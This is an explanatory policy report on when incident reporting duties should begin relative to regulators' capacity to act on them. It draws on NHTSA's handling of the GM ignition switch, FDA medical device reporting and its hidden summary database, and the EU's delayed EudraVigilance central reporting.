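# Sequencing incident reporting rules when reports arrive before anyone can act on them

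## Reporting duties, the capacity to act on them, and why their order matters

Incident reporting rules impose a *reporting duty*, which requires firms to tell a regulator, the public or affected people when a product or service has failed. Governments have written such rules for cars, medical devices, medicines, bank transactions, personal data and, most recently, AI systems. A reporting duty usually accompanies a *duty to act*, which requires a firm or a regulator to investigate, fix or contain the reported problem. The two often begin on different dates. A legislature can create a reporting duty in one vote, but *remediation capacity*, meaning the staff, skills, powers and systems needed to fix reported problems, can take years to build. Lawmakers therefore have to decide whether reports should start before that capacity exists.

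### From event to correction

Incident reporting works in eight steps. An event happens, someone detects it, and someone reports it. The regulator takes in the report, sorts it and investigates. The firm corrects the fault, and other people exposed to the same hazard learn of it. *Intake* is the channel, form and database through which reports arrive. *Triage* is the quick first sorting to decide which reports get a full review.

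The ignition switch that General Motors (GM) fitted to several small cars in the 2000s went through all eight steps, very slowly. The switch could slip out of the "run" position on the road, which shut down the engine and disabled the power steering, power brakes and air bags. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) regulates such faults in the United States, and its Office of Defects Investigation collects reports and decides what to investigate. In *Inadequate Data and Analysis Undermine NHTSA's Efforts* (2015), the Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General reconstructed what information the defects office had received and how it used it.

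In September 2003 the driver of a Saturn Ion told NHTSA that the engine had shut off three times when the driver's knee hit the keys, twice at 65 miles per hour. No crash followed, so this was a *near miss*, an event that could have caused serious harm but did not. Detection and reporting worked, but intake failed because the contractors who entered the complaint filed it under "Unknown or Other" and "Exterior Lighting: Headlights: Switch". GM also classified its own records of the fault inconsistently, coding two employees' accounts as "Engine and Engine Cooling" and "Electrical", and a service bulletin as "Steering".

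By 2014 about 330 complaints arrived each working day. One employee did the initial review of all of them and spent half his day on other work. He judged each complaint within seconds and set aside about 90 percent. In roughly the last year before the recall, 926 complaints arrived about the affected cars, and he forwarded 27 of them.

An investigation could have begun in 2007, when a screener proposed an inquiry into air bags that had failed to deploy in Ions and Chevrolet Cobalts, citing 4 deaths, 11 injuries and 29 crashes. A panel turned the proposal down that November and recorded no reason. According to staff, its members thought that the drivers had not worn seatbelts and that the cars had left the road. The panel asked for monitoring, but the screener who took on the task left in 2008 and nobody replaced him. Also in 2007, two employees reviewed a report in which a Wisconsin state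 trooper identified the ignition switch as the likely reason the air bags had not deployed in a fatal Cobalt crash, but neither employee noted the connection.

GM notified NHTSA of the defect on February 7, 2014, and by the end of March had widened the recall to 2.19 million cars. In the settlement that followed, NHTSA's *Consent Order*, GM admitted that it had missed the legal reporting deadline and agreed to pay the maximum penalty of $35 million. By June 2015 GM's compensation fund had approved 114 death claims.

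A firm, then, can fall behind in detecting a defect, reporting it, repairing it or reaching the owners. A regulator can fall behind in taking in reports, triaging them, investigating them or checking that repairs happen. A later audit by the Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General (2018) found that poor verification of manufacturers' information had hindered NHTSA's oversight of recalls. Adding capacity at one stage does not make up for a shortage at another, so extra screeners at NHTSA would not have produced replacement switches.

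### Three duties and their clocks

Car safety law separates the duty to report from the duty to fix. When it announced the GM settlement, the Department of Transportation said that a manufacturer must notify NHTSA within five business days of determining that a safety defect exists, and must promptly conduct a recall. The consent order also treated the two duties separately. The fine was for the late notice, while other clauses required GM to follow a schedule for replacement parts and to warn NHTSA within 24 hours of confirming a significant change to that schedule.

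The third duty, the regulator's duty to respond, was much less binding. The defects office's written policy gave its division chiefs two weeks to review a proposed investigation, but the chiefs regarded this as a suggestion. In 2013 the office received 56 proposals concerning light vehicles and declined to investigate 32, documenting no justification for 18 of those.

When a reporting deadline starts to run matters as much as how long it is. A *threshold* is the test an event must meet before anyone has to report it. The five-day threshold depends on the manufacturer's own decision that a defect affects safety, so a firm that puts off the decision also puts off the report. The consent order dealt with this by forbidding GM to delay a recall meeting just because it had not yet found the precise cause or a remedy, which meant GM could have to report a fault before it could fix it.

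A second set of reports has a far lower threshold, because nobody has to conclude first that a defect exists. Under the TREAD Act, which Congress passed in 2000, manufacturers send NHTSA quarterly "early warning" data that includes counts of complaints, warranty claims and property damage claims, along with individual reports of every death or injury claim. The regulator therefore receives much more information, and receives it sooner.

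### The arithmetic of a queue

Suppose an office receives 100 reports a week and has 600 staff-hours a week to review them. If a full review takes 10 hours, the office completes 60 a week, so its backlog grows by 40 a week and reaches 2,080 after a year. If it reviews reports in order of arrival, one filed at the end of the year would wait almost 35 weeks, however serious it was. The US Food and Drug Administration had a similar backlog with medical devices.

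If the office adds triage at one hour per report, sorting uses 100 hours and leaves 500, enough for 50 full reviews. The office completes fewer reviews than before, but it can choose them by severity. If 10 of the 100 reports concern grave hazards, and the screeners recognise them, all 10 get a full review in the week they arrive. The 50 reports not chosen that week get only the hour of triage.

Then the legislature lowers the threshold. Reports double to 200 a week, and only one of the additional hundred is grave. Sorting now takes 200 hours, which leaves time for 40 full reviews.

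| Arrangement | Reports a week | Hours spent sorting | Full reviews | Reports without full review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order of arrival | 100 | 0 | 60 | 40 |
| Triage | 100 | 100 | 50 | 50 |
| Triage, lower threshold | 200 | 200 | 40 | 160 |

In general, an office with *H* hours that spends *t* hours sorting each of *n* reports and *r* hours on each review completes (*H* − *tn*)/*r* reviews. With the numbers above, it completes no reviews at 600 reports a week, because sorting takes all the staff's time.

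If sorting were perfect, the 11 grave reports would still fit easily into the 40 review places. But suppose screeners mistake one harmless report in five for an urgent one. At 100 reports a week, they flag 18 harmless reports and 10 grave ones, all of which fit into the 50 review places. At 200 reports, they flag about 38 harmless reports and 11 grave ones, 49 in all, for 40 places. Since the screeners cannot tell these apart, the office reviews about nine of the grave cases, down from ten. In this example, 700 staff-hours instead of 600 would restore the 50 reviews. That is a fairly small increase, but somebody has to supply the extra hours before the new reports arrive.

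A change in penalties can have the same effect as a change in the threshold. If a firm can be fined for failing to report but not for filing a pointless report, it has reason to report doubtful cases to protect itself. This is called *defensive reporting*, and the standard example is banks' reports of suspicious activity.

The model is too pessimistic in one respect, because it treats every report as a separate job. Many reports about the same fault need only one investigation, and some faults show up only as a pattern across complaints that each look trivial. Extra reports can help with such faults if the office files them consistently enough to search.

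### Building capacity first

The general argument against starting early comes from research on government in poor countries. In *Capability Traps*, Pritchett, Woolcock and Andrews describe *premature load bearing*, in which unrealistic expectations about how fast an administration can improve place demands on it that "cause capability to weaken (if not collapse)". On this view, an overloaded office falls short of its new task and also gets worse at the work it could already do.

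Customs records from Kenya and Pakistan show that the rate officials actually collected rose with the official tariff until the official rate reached about 60 percent. Beyond that point, the collected rate stopped rising and the gap between law and practice grew. In countries where the legal procedure for a building permit takes more than 300 days, firms reported waiting 47 days on average, compared with 58 days where it takes under 200. One reading is that once the rules exceed what officials can enforce, applicants stop following them and make private deals. Effective States and Inclusive Development, a research programme, cites this evidence against the hope that "stretch targets" create pressure for progress, and argues that the targets instead caused weak organisations to break down.

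NHTSA is a much stronger institution than the ones in these studies, but parts of its early warning system look similar. The duty to file was in force by 2004, but the office introduced its statistical tests between 2006 and 2009. Staff who interpreted the results told the auditors they had no background in statistics. The agency had never used its power to inspect manufacturers' records, and the office's director described an "honor system". Some firms wrote "strange odor" in their reports to avoid the word "fire". One maker of recreational vehicles filed none of the required data for about ten years, although the office had noticed the omission in 2004. NHTSA did not collapse under the load, and by its own count it completed 1,060 defect investigations in the decade before the audit. Its reporting duty weakened because nobody checked the filings, which is a milder failure than the theory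 predicts.

In *Administrative Law, Filter Failure, and Information Capture* (2010), Wendy Wagner, a professor of administrative law, studied the volume of comments that interest groups send to American agencies drafting new rules. Agencies must consider everything they receive, and senders bear none of the burden of reading it. Courts, by contrast, limit the length of briefs. Wagner calls the lack of such limits *filter failure*. It leads to *information capture*, in which the parties with the most resources dominate a decision because no one else can keep up. This can happen even when officials resist it, and even when nobody intends it.

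People who comment on a draft rule want to win an argument, while a firm reporting its own failure would often prefer that nobody noticed. Wagner's later work, *Incomprehensibility and the Law* (2020), is closer to the second situation. It describes a company that complies with a disclosure mandate by burying the important fact in a "haystack of superfluous filings". She proposes making the sender legally responsible for whether the intended reader can reasonably understand the message.

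That remedy does not require postponing the reporting duty. It moves work from the regulator to the firm, and the car records suggest there was a lot of work to move. Manufacturers had 24 codes for classifying faults in vehicles that may have over 15,000 components, and an air bag part inside a seat could go under any of three codes. When a manufacturer asked which code to use, the office left the choice to the manufacturer. The office's investigative chiefs considered the resulting totals of little use. A clearer form would have helped them even if the office had hired no more investigators.

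### Requiring reports first

The opposite position rests on how disclosure affects the firm that must disclose. Fung, Graham and Weil (2007) argue in *Full Disclosure* that publishing factual information can create incentives to reduce risks, because businesses and officials respond when others can compare their records. On this account, a report may do some good before any regulator reads it. Fung, Weil and colleagues (2002) observe in *The Political Economy of Transparency* that disclosure systems begin as "unlikely compromises", and that some then improve while others decay into costly paperwork. If the systems that improve do so through use, a government that waits for a finished system before requiring reports may wait indefinitely.

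Advocates of early reporting often go beyond the incentive argument and claim that reports reveal how large a problem is, which helps the regulator get staff and money. This is plausible, but the GM ignition switch case gives it mixed support. The inspector general could show what NHTSA had missed only because the evidence was on file, including 9,266 consumer complaints and about 15,600 field reports on the affected cars. NHTSA accepted all 17 of the resulting recommendations, and the transportation secretary used the case to urge Congress to raise the maximum fine from $35 million to $300 million. But complaints had risen from about 178 each working day in 2012 to about 330 in 2014 while one person still did the first reading. The inspector general had recommended a study of staffing needs in 2011 but did not receive it until April 2015. The growing number of reports had not created enough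 pressure alone, and the pressure came from a scandal after the deaths.

The Wisconsin trooper's file provides better support for early reporting. In February 2007 the crash investigators searched NHTSA's public website and found five complaints about Cobalt ignitions switching off while the car was moving, three of which mentioned a knee or leg touching the key or key chain. From these and the wreck they worked out the probable cause, seven years before the recall. Because the complaints were public and searchable, people outside the agency could use them even though the agency itself could not. A confidential reporting system would not have had this benefit.

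Even proponents of disclosure do not expect it to work by default. Fung and colleagues examined 18 policies and concluded that such measures are frequently ineffective or counterproductive. According to a review in The American Prospect, their book's conditions for success include users with the "will, capacity, and cognitive tools" to improve their choices. Where the main user is a regulator, that condition supports much of the argument for building capacity first.

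Law professors Omri Ben-Shahar and Carl Schneider reject the optimistic view altogether. In *More Than You Wanted to Know*, Ben-Shahar (2014) writes that disclosure "does not work, cannot be fixed, and can do more harm than good". The two had made the case earlier in *The Failure of Mandated Disclosure* (2010), which traces the failure to the politics of passing mandates, the incentives of those who must disclose, and people's limited ability to use the information. *Defending Disclosure*, a reply in The Regulatory Review, objects that they overreach and ignore many situations in which disclosure seems to work.

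Their main target is the fine print that consumers click through. Their point about inattentive consumers applies poorly to incident reports, because a defect investigator is paid to read and has legal powers. But their point about politics fits incident reporting well. A reporting mandate lets a legislature respond to a disaster at little immediate cost to the public budget, which makes it easy to pass the duty and forget the office that has to read the reports.

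### Devices for phasing in a duty

Lawmakers can also phase in a duty, and there are five common ways to do so. A *fixed-date start* begins the duty on a set date, whether or not the supporting institutions are ready. A *readiness trigger* begins it only once a stated condition is met, such as a database passing an audit. *Tiering* starts the duty earlier, or applies it more strictly, for larger firms or more serious events. *Summary reporting* lets firms file periodic totals for known, repeated problems instead of reporting each event separately. A *penalty-free period* makes the duty binding from the first day but suspends fines while firms learn to comply.

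Each device has a drawback. A readiness trigger gives anyone who dislikes the duty a reason to leave the condition unmet. Summary reporting shortens the queue by removing detail, which the regulator must then request when a total looks wrong. For example, NHTSA staff cannot trace a number in the quarterly counts to a vehicle or an incident without asking the manufacturer for more information. They made an average of 23 such requests a year between 2006 and 2009, and an average of four a year between 2010 and 2014, as their workload grew.

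## Medical device reports in the United States, from 1984 to the present

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has required manufacturers to report medical device failures since 1984. The requirement took effect before the agency could analyse the reports properly, and in 1990 Congress extended it to hospitals before the FDA had written the detailed rules. The agency later let some firms file summaries to cope with the volume, and it kept those summaries out of its public database until 2019.

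### The first mandatory reports

In 1976 Congress gave the FDA broad authority over medical devices, from tongue depressors to pacemakers. Most manufacturers still did not have to tell the agency when a device killed or injured someone. The FDA depended mainly on voluntary reports, which it stored in a computer file called the Device Experience Network. In 1973 ECRI, a non-profit research institute, had advised the FDA to build a more ambitious system that would analyze trends and receive 7 to 15 percent of the device bureau's budget. Instead the FDA placed the network in its compliance division, whose staff treated each report as a possible violation by one firm and rarely compared similar devices.

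The General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, criticised this arrangement. GAO (1983) found that the FDA had determined a likely cause in only 13 percent of reported cases. It recommended that the agency make reporting mandatory for manufacturers and develop the ability to spot trends across a type of device. Mandatory reporting needed a regulation, and the White House budget office had already turned down one draft. To spot trends, the FDA needed analysts and a standard vocabulary, so that staff could group reports about the same kind of fault.

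The regulation came first. From 1984, it required manufacturers to report deaths, serious injuries, and malfunctions likely to cause death or serious injury if they happened again. The malfunction category brought near misses into the system.

The 1984 rule did not require hospitals to report device failures, although most failures came to light there. GAO's *Medical Devices* (1986) examined how hospitals handled problems with ten devices. The hospitals knew about most of the problems but reported only 51 percent of them to an outside organisation, such as the manufacturer, usually by word of mouth. Less than 1 percent reached the FDA, according to the summary in GAO's *Medical Device Reporting* (1997), and the more serious a problem was, the less likely the FDA was to hear of it. The rule could do little about this because manufacturers could not report failures they had not heard about.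 GAO suggested collecting information from a representative sample instead.

The mandatory reporting rule multiplied the FDA's workload. The agency received about 2,500 reports a year under the voluntary system and about 18,000 a year in the first three years of the mandatory one. GAO's *Medical Devices* (1989) describes a constant backlog, including more than 10,000 malfunction reports that the FDA had not finished analyzing. The analysts had no written procedures and lacked data-processing skills. They closed about 62 percent of reports as "baseline data", to keep for later comparison. A third of the device firms that the FDA inspected did not know the rule existed. Reports had increased sevenfold with only partial compliance, so better enforcement would have made the backlog longer.

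### Extending the duty to hospitals

Congress responded to the missing hospital reports with the Safe Medical Devices Act of 1990. The act required hospitals, nursing homes and similar facilities to report a death to both the FDA and the manufacturer within ten working days. They had to report serious injuries to the manufacturer, or to the FDA if they did not know who had made the device. Each facility also had to send the FDA a summary of its reports twice a year.

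The Act gave the government until November 1991 to issue the regulation for hospitals. That month the FDA published a "tentative" version, which it could not enforce. The final regulation followed in December 1995 and took effect on July 31, 1996. In the meantime, the statute required hospitals to report, but the instructions on training staff, keeping records and writing procedures were voluntary. Distributors also had to report, and Congress had planned for delay in their regulation. If the FDA took longer than 18 months to issue it, the proposed text would automatically become law, which it did.

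The Congressional Budget Office had predicted about 40,000 additional reports a year from hospitals and other facilities. The FDA received about 3,200 a year between 1992 and 1995, and at least 57 percent of them were not required by the Act. Of the required death and injury reports, 40 percent arrived late. The FDA had mailed the tentative rules to more than 150,000 facilities and individuals in 1992, but in a survey the next year of 468 facilities in three states, only 46 percent knew about the requirements.

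The gap is clearest in reports of deaths. Over those four years, manufacturers reported 5,976 deaths to the FDA, and treatment facilities reported 978. The difference overstates the number of violations, because manufacturers had to forward any death that a health professional reported to them, while facilities had to report only deaths in which they thought a device had played a part. But the FDA concluded in 1993 that there was "obviously gross underreporting or misunderstanding".

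It is hard to say how much of this the missing regulation caused. FDA officials blamed it in part, along with staff turnover in hospitals, fear of lawsuits and their own limited education and enforcement efforts. They had too few inspectors for more than 70,000 regulated facilities. An earlier regulation would have given inspectors something to enforce but would not have increased their number.

### The malfunction backlog

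Manufacturers' reports, by contrast, rose much faster than the FDA could handle. Manufacturers sent about 75,200 reports in fiscal years 1987 to 1990 and 282,700 in the following four, nearly four times as many. FDA officials attributed the increase to better compliance and to an unexpectedly large number of complaints about silicone breast implants, which made up almost a third of manufacturers' reports from 1992 to 1994.

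The agency had about 80 full-time posts for device reporting in 1996, counting computer support and field staff, and a budget of about $8 million. Of these staff, only 15 clinical analysts, nearly all of them nurses, evaluated the reports. About 100,000 reports arrived in 1995, so each analyst would have had to read around 27 every working day to cover them all. In practice, a computer screened reports of known complications and passed a sample to the analysts.

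Between March 1994 and April 1995, the FDA built up a backlog of about 48,900 malfunction reports. The immediate bottleneck was data entry, because the agency lacked the money for its contractor to hire more people. It chose to enter reports of deaths and serious injuries at once and leave malfunction reports until it had the resources, which delayed processing and review of the backlog for nearly two years.

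Putting deaths first ranks reports by the harm already done, which can differ from the harm the agency could still prevent. Suppose a ventilator alarm fails ten times while a nurse is in the room. Nobody is hurt, so the manufacturer files ten malfunction reports. The eleventh failure happens at night with no nurse present, and the patient dies. An office that sorts by outcome reads the report of the death first, while the ten reports that could have prevented it are still waiting to be typed in. The imaginary office in the queue example avoided this because its screeners could recognise a grave hazard before anyone was hurt.

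The FDA replied that staff had screened the malfunction reports for urgent hazards and that the backlog had not compromised public health. Such screening would catch a report that was alarming on its own but would be much worse at detecting patterns, because analysts could not search for related reports that were not yet in the database. Some manufacturers proposed abolishing malfunction reports, which made up about a third of what they filed. An FDA official rejected the idea, saying that the agency would then learn about a dangerous device only after it had killed or injured someone.

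No one can establish whether the delay did harm, because the FDA did not record how long it took to review reports or how long manufacturers took to fix the faults. GAO's auditors checked 30 reports that had originated in hospitals, and 29 gave neither a final cause nor a corrective action. In the early 1980s, FDA staff had closed each case with a conclusion about its cause, but they gave this up as too laborious when the number of reports grew. This fits the theory of premature load bearing better than anything in the car safety records, because an overloaded office stopped doing work it had previously managed.

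The reports were still useful. By the FDA's count, 1,099 of the 4,365 device recalls it classified between 1985 and 1995 were associated with them. In February 1985 a child plugged the loose lead of an apnea monitor, which tracks a baby's breathing, into a power cord and electrocuted the baby. By June the FDA had issued a safety alert and written to 31 manufacturers, all of which either changed their leads or explained why their product was safe. The agency was slower to act on hospital beds, whose rails can trap frail patients. The evidence was scattered across reports of 102 entrapments, 68 of them fatal, which arrived over five and a half years before the agency decided in July 1995 to issue an alert.

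### Sampling hospitals

GAO's 1986 sampling proposal came up again in the 1990s as a way to reduce the load. ECRI argued that duplicate reports were diverting money from analysis to data entry, and that only a sample of hospitals should have to report. An association of equipment manufacturers objected that hospitals differ too much for a small sample to represent them. A safety coordinator at a Boston hospital feared that facilities outside the sample would stop reporting entirely. A sample might also miss failures of rarely used devices.

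The FDA tried the idea in pilot projects and, by GAO's account, put a permanent network called MedSun into operation in 2010. It covers more than 350 facilities, which receive information from the FDA about the problems they report. GAO recorded that each files an average of 7.5 reports a year, compared with 0.045 per hospital before. Participating hospitals are probably more willing to report than most, so the comparison overstates the network's effect, but that willingness alone is unlikely to explain a 160-fold difference. The FDA also said that MedSun reports were often its first sign of a problem.

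The FDA did not fully adopt other recommendations. It introduced a triage system called "code blue" to flag urgent reports, but had no plans to compile statistics on its response times. It also declined to publish trend analyses for hospitals and manufacturers, citing a staff shortage and the manufacturers' own duty to analyse trends.

### Summary reporting and the surgical stapler

The 1995 regulation allowed the FDA to exempt a firm from any of the reporting requirements or to change how often the firm reported. The agency used this power to create *alternative summary reporting*. A manufacturer with an exemption sent a spreadsheet, typically each quarter, with one line per event instead of a full report on each. Each line contained codes for the device and the fault but no narrative.

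Larry Kessler, a former FDA official who helped to design the programme, explained its purpose in Kaiser Health News' 2019 investigation, *Hidden FDA Reports Detail Harm Caused By Scores Of Medical Devices*. About 15 people were reviewing thousands of reports a month, many so alike that reading them one by one was "mind-numbing". A spreadsheet let them look quickly for new faults or a sudden rise in old ones. Jeff Shuren, the head of the FDA's device centre, gave a similar defence in the 2019 *Statement on agency's efforts to increase transparency in medical device reporting*, writing that the programme covered well-known risks, often already described on the label, and freed staff to look for less understood ones.

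Surgical staplers, which cut and seal tissue during operations, were among the first products in the programme because they malfunctioned so often. When one fails to seal a major blood vessel, the patient can bleed to death within minutes. Douglas Kwazneski, a surgeon, was helping to remove an appendix when the stapler locked. He searched the FDA's public database, MAUDE, and found nothing. He then surveyed leading surgeons, and more than two-thirds had experienced a stapler malfunction or knew a colleague who had. He told Kaiser Health News that it "seemed like a cover-up."

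In 2016 the public database received 84 reports of stapler injuries or malfunctions, while the FDA received nearly 10,000 malfunction reports through the spreadsheets. Few people outside the agency knew about the spreadsheet reports. Robert Califf, a former FDA commissioner, said he had never heard of the programme, and neither had ECRI's device experts. A consultant to manufacturers said a sales representative could print a product's short public record and show it to a doctor as evidence of safety.

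The FDA said it had kept the spreadsheets secret because they did not fit the format of the public database. From 2017 it required firms to file a public "companion" report giving the number of events in each spreadsheet. In June 2019, three months after the Kaiser investigation, it revoked the last 13 of 108 exemptions and published the data.

Kaiser Health News' *Five Things We Found In The FDA's Hidden Device Database* puts the FDA's release at 5.7 million incidents, while MedTech Dive and others reported more than six million. The larger figure is the number of records, and the FDA's *MDR Data Files* page explains that these include supplements, which update an earlier report on the same event. Kaiser's journalists counted each report number once, which removed the supplements. But some firms used one number for several events, so the number of separate events probably lies between the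 two totals.

The starting dates also differ. The FDA dates the programme to 1997, whereas Kessler remembered a launch in 2000. The FDA's date is the better one, since firms were already filing in 1999, the year its surviving published files begin.

The files' contents support part of the FDA's case. Blood glucose meters accounted for 2.4 million of the incidents and dental implants for 2.1 million, which together made up almost four-fifths of the total. Both are very common products with familiar faults, and reading millions of narratives about them would have been a poor use of 15 reviewers' time. But the files also contained more than 66,000 stapler malfunctions and nearly half a million reports about breast implants. They included 176 deaths, although the programme excluded all deaths except certain cardiac arrests in patients with older heart valves. Kaiser's journalists identified 59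 deaths that did not qualify and found apparent corrections for only eight.

The FDA's decision to hide the reports is much harder to defend than its decision to summarise them, because it could have published the spreadsheets in their original format, as it eventually did. It had also held the stapler figures for almost two decades without tightening its controls on staplers, but it began a safety review soon after the press made the figures public. Fierce Biotech's *FDA shutters its alternative device report database* gives the review's results as more than 32,000 malfunctions, over 9,000 serious injuries and 366 deaths. The FDA then proposed moving staplers into a higher risk class, and had done so by October 2021. As with the GM ignition switch, outside attention seems to have prompted action that the accumulated reports had not.

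### Late reports from manufacturers

Manufacturers have 30 days to report an event, or five working days for certain urgent ones. In March 2025, Alexander Everhart of Washington University in St. Louis and colleagues published a study in *The BMJ* of how often manufacturers meet the 30-day limit. They examined the first reports that manufacturers filed on each event between September 2019 and December 2022, about 4.4 million reports. For each, they compared the date the manufacturer said it learned of the event with the date the FDA received the report.

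Manufacturers filed 71 percent of reports on time and 13.6 percent, about 600,000, late, according to the study covered in BMJ Group's *Over 1.2 million medical device side-effect reports not submitted within legal timeframe*. Two-thirds of the reports known to be late arrived more than six months after the manufacturer learned of the event. The headline overstates what the study established, because the 1.2 million also includes some 685,000 reports with missing or impossible dates, and it is unknown how many of those were late.

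| Type of event | Reports | Known to be late | Share late |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death | 13,587 | 1,004 | 7% |
| Injury | 1,552,268 | 198,051 | 13% |
| Malfunction | 2,866,693 | 401,442 | 14% |

Manufacturers sent malfunction reports late about twice as often as death reports. In the 1990s, the FDA had held up these early warnings after they arrived.

Three firms filed most of the late reports. Schneider (2025), in *Study: Nearly one-third of device adverse event reports were late or missing data*, attributes 25.2 percent to Becton Dickinson, 19.5 percent to Medtronic and 10.1 percent to Dentsply. Late reports also often arrived in large batches. Reports on one glucose monitor made up 7 percent of them, and all were filed in the month its maker announced a recall.

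The study could not show whether firms were concealing problems or taking time to verify them, and it could not measure any harm to patients. Neither reason is a legal excuse for missing the deadline. Because three firms account for more than half of the known late reports, the FDA could address much of the problem with a few enforcement cases, which would need far less staff than reading every report sooner. The researchers proposed using existing penalties and publishing the names of the worst offenders. They also favoured *active surveillance*, in which a regulator searches insurance claims and health records for signs of harm rather than waiting for manufacturers to report it. The FDA has worked on such a system since 2012.

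### Two million reports a year

The volume has grown enormously since GAO's audits.

| Period | Reports a year | Reports counted |
|---|---|---|
| Before the 1984 rule | about 2,500 | Voluntary reports |
| First three years of the rule | about 18,000 | All reports |
| 1991–94 | about 70,600 | Manufacturers' reports |
| 1995 | about 100,000 | All reports |
| 2026 | over 2 million | All reports |

These figures do not measure how dangerous devices have become. More people use medical devices, firms' reporting habits change, and a hospital and a manufacturer may each report the same event. Some routine reports that once went into spreadsheets now appear in the main database. In reports received between late April and late August 2026, the most common problem was a dental implant failing to fuse with the bone, with 172,790 mentions, according to openFDA, the agency's public data service.

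The FDA still accepts summaries. Its Voluntary Malfunction Summary Reporting Program, set up in 2018, lets makers of more than 5,600 types of device report malfunctions quarterly. Deaths and serious injuries do not qualify, the summaries are public, and the FDA can demand individual reports when it needs them. These conditions address the main complaints about the old programme. But patient advocates point out that a summary of 156 events looks like one report unless the reader notices the number inside it.

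The agency also kept and continued to use its general power to grant exemptions. *Medical device makers have gotten worse at disclosing when their products harm* (Kenner, 2026) describes a second study in *The BMJ*, published in November 2026, which found that firms were still summarising patient harms under exemptions the FDA had never made public. In 11 percent of these summaries, firms wrongly stated that the summary covered a single event, which hid nearly 12,000 events. That number is small compared with two million reports a year. A more serious weakness is that 57 percent described harm without identifying any problem with the device or its use, which leaves an analyst with little to investigate.

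In March 2026 the FDA launched a single system to replace seven databases for drugs, devices, food and other products, which had cost about $37 million a year to run. The FDA's commissioner at the time, Marty Makary, had called device reporting "haphazard" in 2013, when he was a professor at Johns Hopkins. The agency planned to move device reports into the new system by the end of May. In mid-July, *Capitol Forum Analysis of June MAUDE Data* (2026) still used the old device database and described it as updated monthly.

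The FDA expects the new system to save about $120 million over five years. It did not state in its announcement how many people review device reports. GAO's count of about 80 posts dates from 1996, when the FDA received about a twentieth as many reports as it does today. Better software should help staff take in reports and search for patterns, but they still have to investigate what it finds and make sure firms follow through. The FDA has trouble with follow-through elsewhere too. Hilzenrath (2026), in *The Drugs and Devices Have Been on the Market for Years*, found that many of the safety and effectiveness studies that companies must complete after approval were behind schedule or overdue.

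## European drug and device reporting: duties tied to a working database

The FDA made device reporting compulsory before it could process the reports. When the European Union reformed its drug safety rules in 2010, it delayed part of the change until a central database was ready. Drug companies would start sending all their reports directly to the database only after an independent auditor had checked that it worked, which took until 2017. The EU later set a similar condition for medical devices. Manufacturers have had to report serious incidents under the current device law since 2021, but the database module meant to receive the reports was still unfinished in late 2025.

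### Monitoring medicines after approval

Before approval, companies test a medicine on fairly few patients for a limited time. Rare side effects, and those that take years to appear, may be discovered only when many more people use it. *Pharmacovigilance* is the work of detecting, assessing, understanding and preventing such effects. The European Medicines Agency (EMA) shares this work with national drug regulators. EMA's *One-year report on human medicines pharmacovigilance tasks of the European Medicines Agency* (2014) cites a European Commission estimate that adverse drug reactions cause 197,000 deaths a year in the EU.

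Each report describes a suspected reaction in one patient. A *safety signal* is information about one or more reactions that a medicine may have caused and that deserve further investigation. Analysts often find signals by comparing how frequently a reaction is reported for different drugs. Suppose a database holds 1,000 reports on one drug, and 30 of them mention hearing loss. If only 1 percent of reports on other drugs mention it, hearing loss is reported about three times as often as expected and should be investigated. The excess does not prove that the drug damages hearing, since its users may be older than average, or a news story may have prompted people to report. Duplicates also distort the comparison. If ten of the 30 reports are copies of others, the true share is 20 in 990, or about 2 percent.

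### What began in 2012 and what waited

The reform consisted of a regulation and a directive, both published on 31 December 2010. Most of it took effect on fixed dates. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) No 1235/2010* (2010) applied from 2 July 2012, and Directive 2010/84/EU from 21 July 2012.

That month EMA's new Pharmacovigilance Risk Assessment Committee (PRAC) began work. Its members are safety experts from each member state, independent scientists, and representatives of patients and health professionals. PRAC assesses signals and recommends what to do about them. EMA also introduced procedures for detecting signals, planning for known risks and holding urgent EU-wide reviews. Arlett (2012), in *Implementation of the new pharmacovigilance legislation*, counted more than 30 new or amended major processes. Companies had until 2 July 2012 to send EMA basic data on every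 medicine authorised in the EU, which would help staff identify the products named in reports.

Direct central reporting could not begin until EudraVigilance, the EU database of suspected side effects, was fully working. The regulation set this condition by rewriting Article 24 of Regulation 726/2004. EMA would first specify the database's functions with the member states and the Commission. An independent auditor would then test the database, PRAC would make a recommendation, and EMA's Management Board would confirm and announce that the database had "achieved full functionality". Under paragraph 3 of the directive's *Article 2 Transitional provisions*, companies would have to report to EudraVigilance from six months after the announcement.

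A second trigger covered periodic safety reports, which are company reviews of the accumulated evidence on a medicine. These reports needed a separate repository, with its own audit and 12 months' notice. EMA was running a pilot version in January 2015, and the Management Board approved the repository that June. Its use became compulsory on 13 June 2016, the date given in the Board's meeting highlights (EMA, 2015).

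### Reporting during the wait

EudraVigilance had been running since December 2001, so the trigger depended on an improved version. Until that was ready, companies had 15 days from learning of a serious suspected reaction in the EU to report it to the national authority of the country where it happened. The authority then had another 15 days to pass the report to EudraVigilance. Companies reported serious reactions outside the EU to EMA, and to national authorities that asked for them. Each country could also require reports of non-serious reactions within 90 days.

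The basic duty to report serious harm therefore applied throughout, and the trigger postponed only smaller changes. Until those took effect, a serious case could take 30 days to reach the central database instead of 15, companies had to deal with many national authorities instead of one database, and some countries did not collect reports of milder reactions.

Meanwhile, PRAC could start work with the old database. In the reform's first year, EMA received about 175,000 more reports than before, and 47 percent of the confirmed signals it detected led to changes in a medicine's label. A signal about codeine overdoses in children treated for pain led to an EU-wide review. One common type of review now took less than 8 months, compared with less than 15 in previous years. The EU had set up the committee to judge the evidence more than five years before it widened the flow of reports, whereas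 the FDA had widened the flow of device reports first.

### Nearly seven years to central reporting

In December 2011 EMA's Management Board ranked public health work first, transparency second and simplification, mainly for companies, third. Central reporting served all three aims to some degree, but EMA called it "simplified reporting", which may partly explain why it came late. Arlett expected central reporting in 2016 and planned to use existing systems "until budget available".

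The Board approved the list of functions to audit only in December 2013, three years after the law was published. The new system had to forward each report to the right national authority, give companies and the public suitable access, and supply reports to the World Health Organization. It also had to convert more than ten million old reports to a new format.

In 2016 EMA delayed the launch by four months, to November 2017. According to pharmaphorum's *EU drug safety reporting system delayed*, the system would not have performed well enough to meet the expected demand. EMA's *EudraVigilance Change Management Planning* (2016) also mentions the need to share resources with other computer projects. The plan scheduled two weeks of audit fieldwork in February 2017 and a return visit in April to check on earlier findings. Genov (2017) told drug companies in *Update on EudraVigilance Auditable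 Requirements project* that the Board had announced full functionality on 22 May. Direct reporting began on 22 November, and from then on companies also had to report non-serious reactions throughout the EU.

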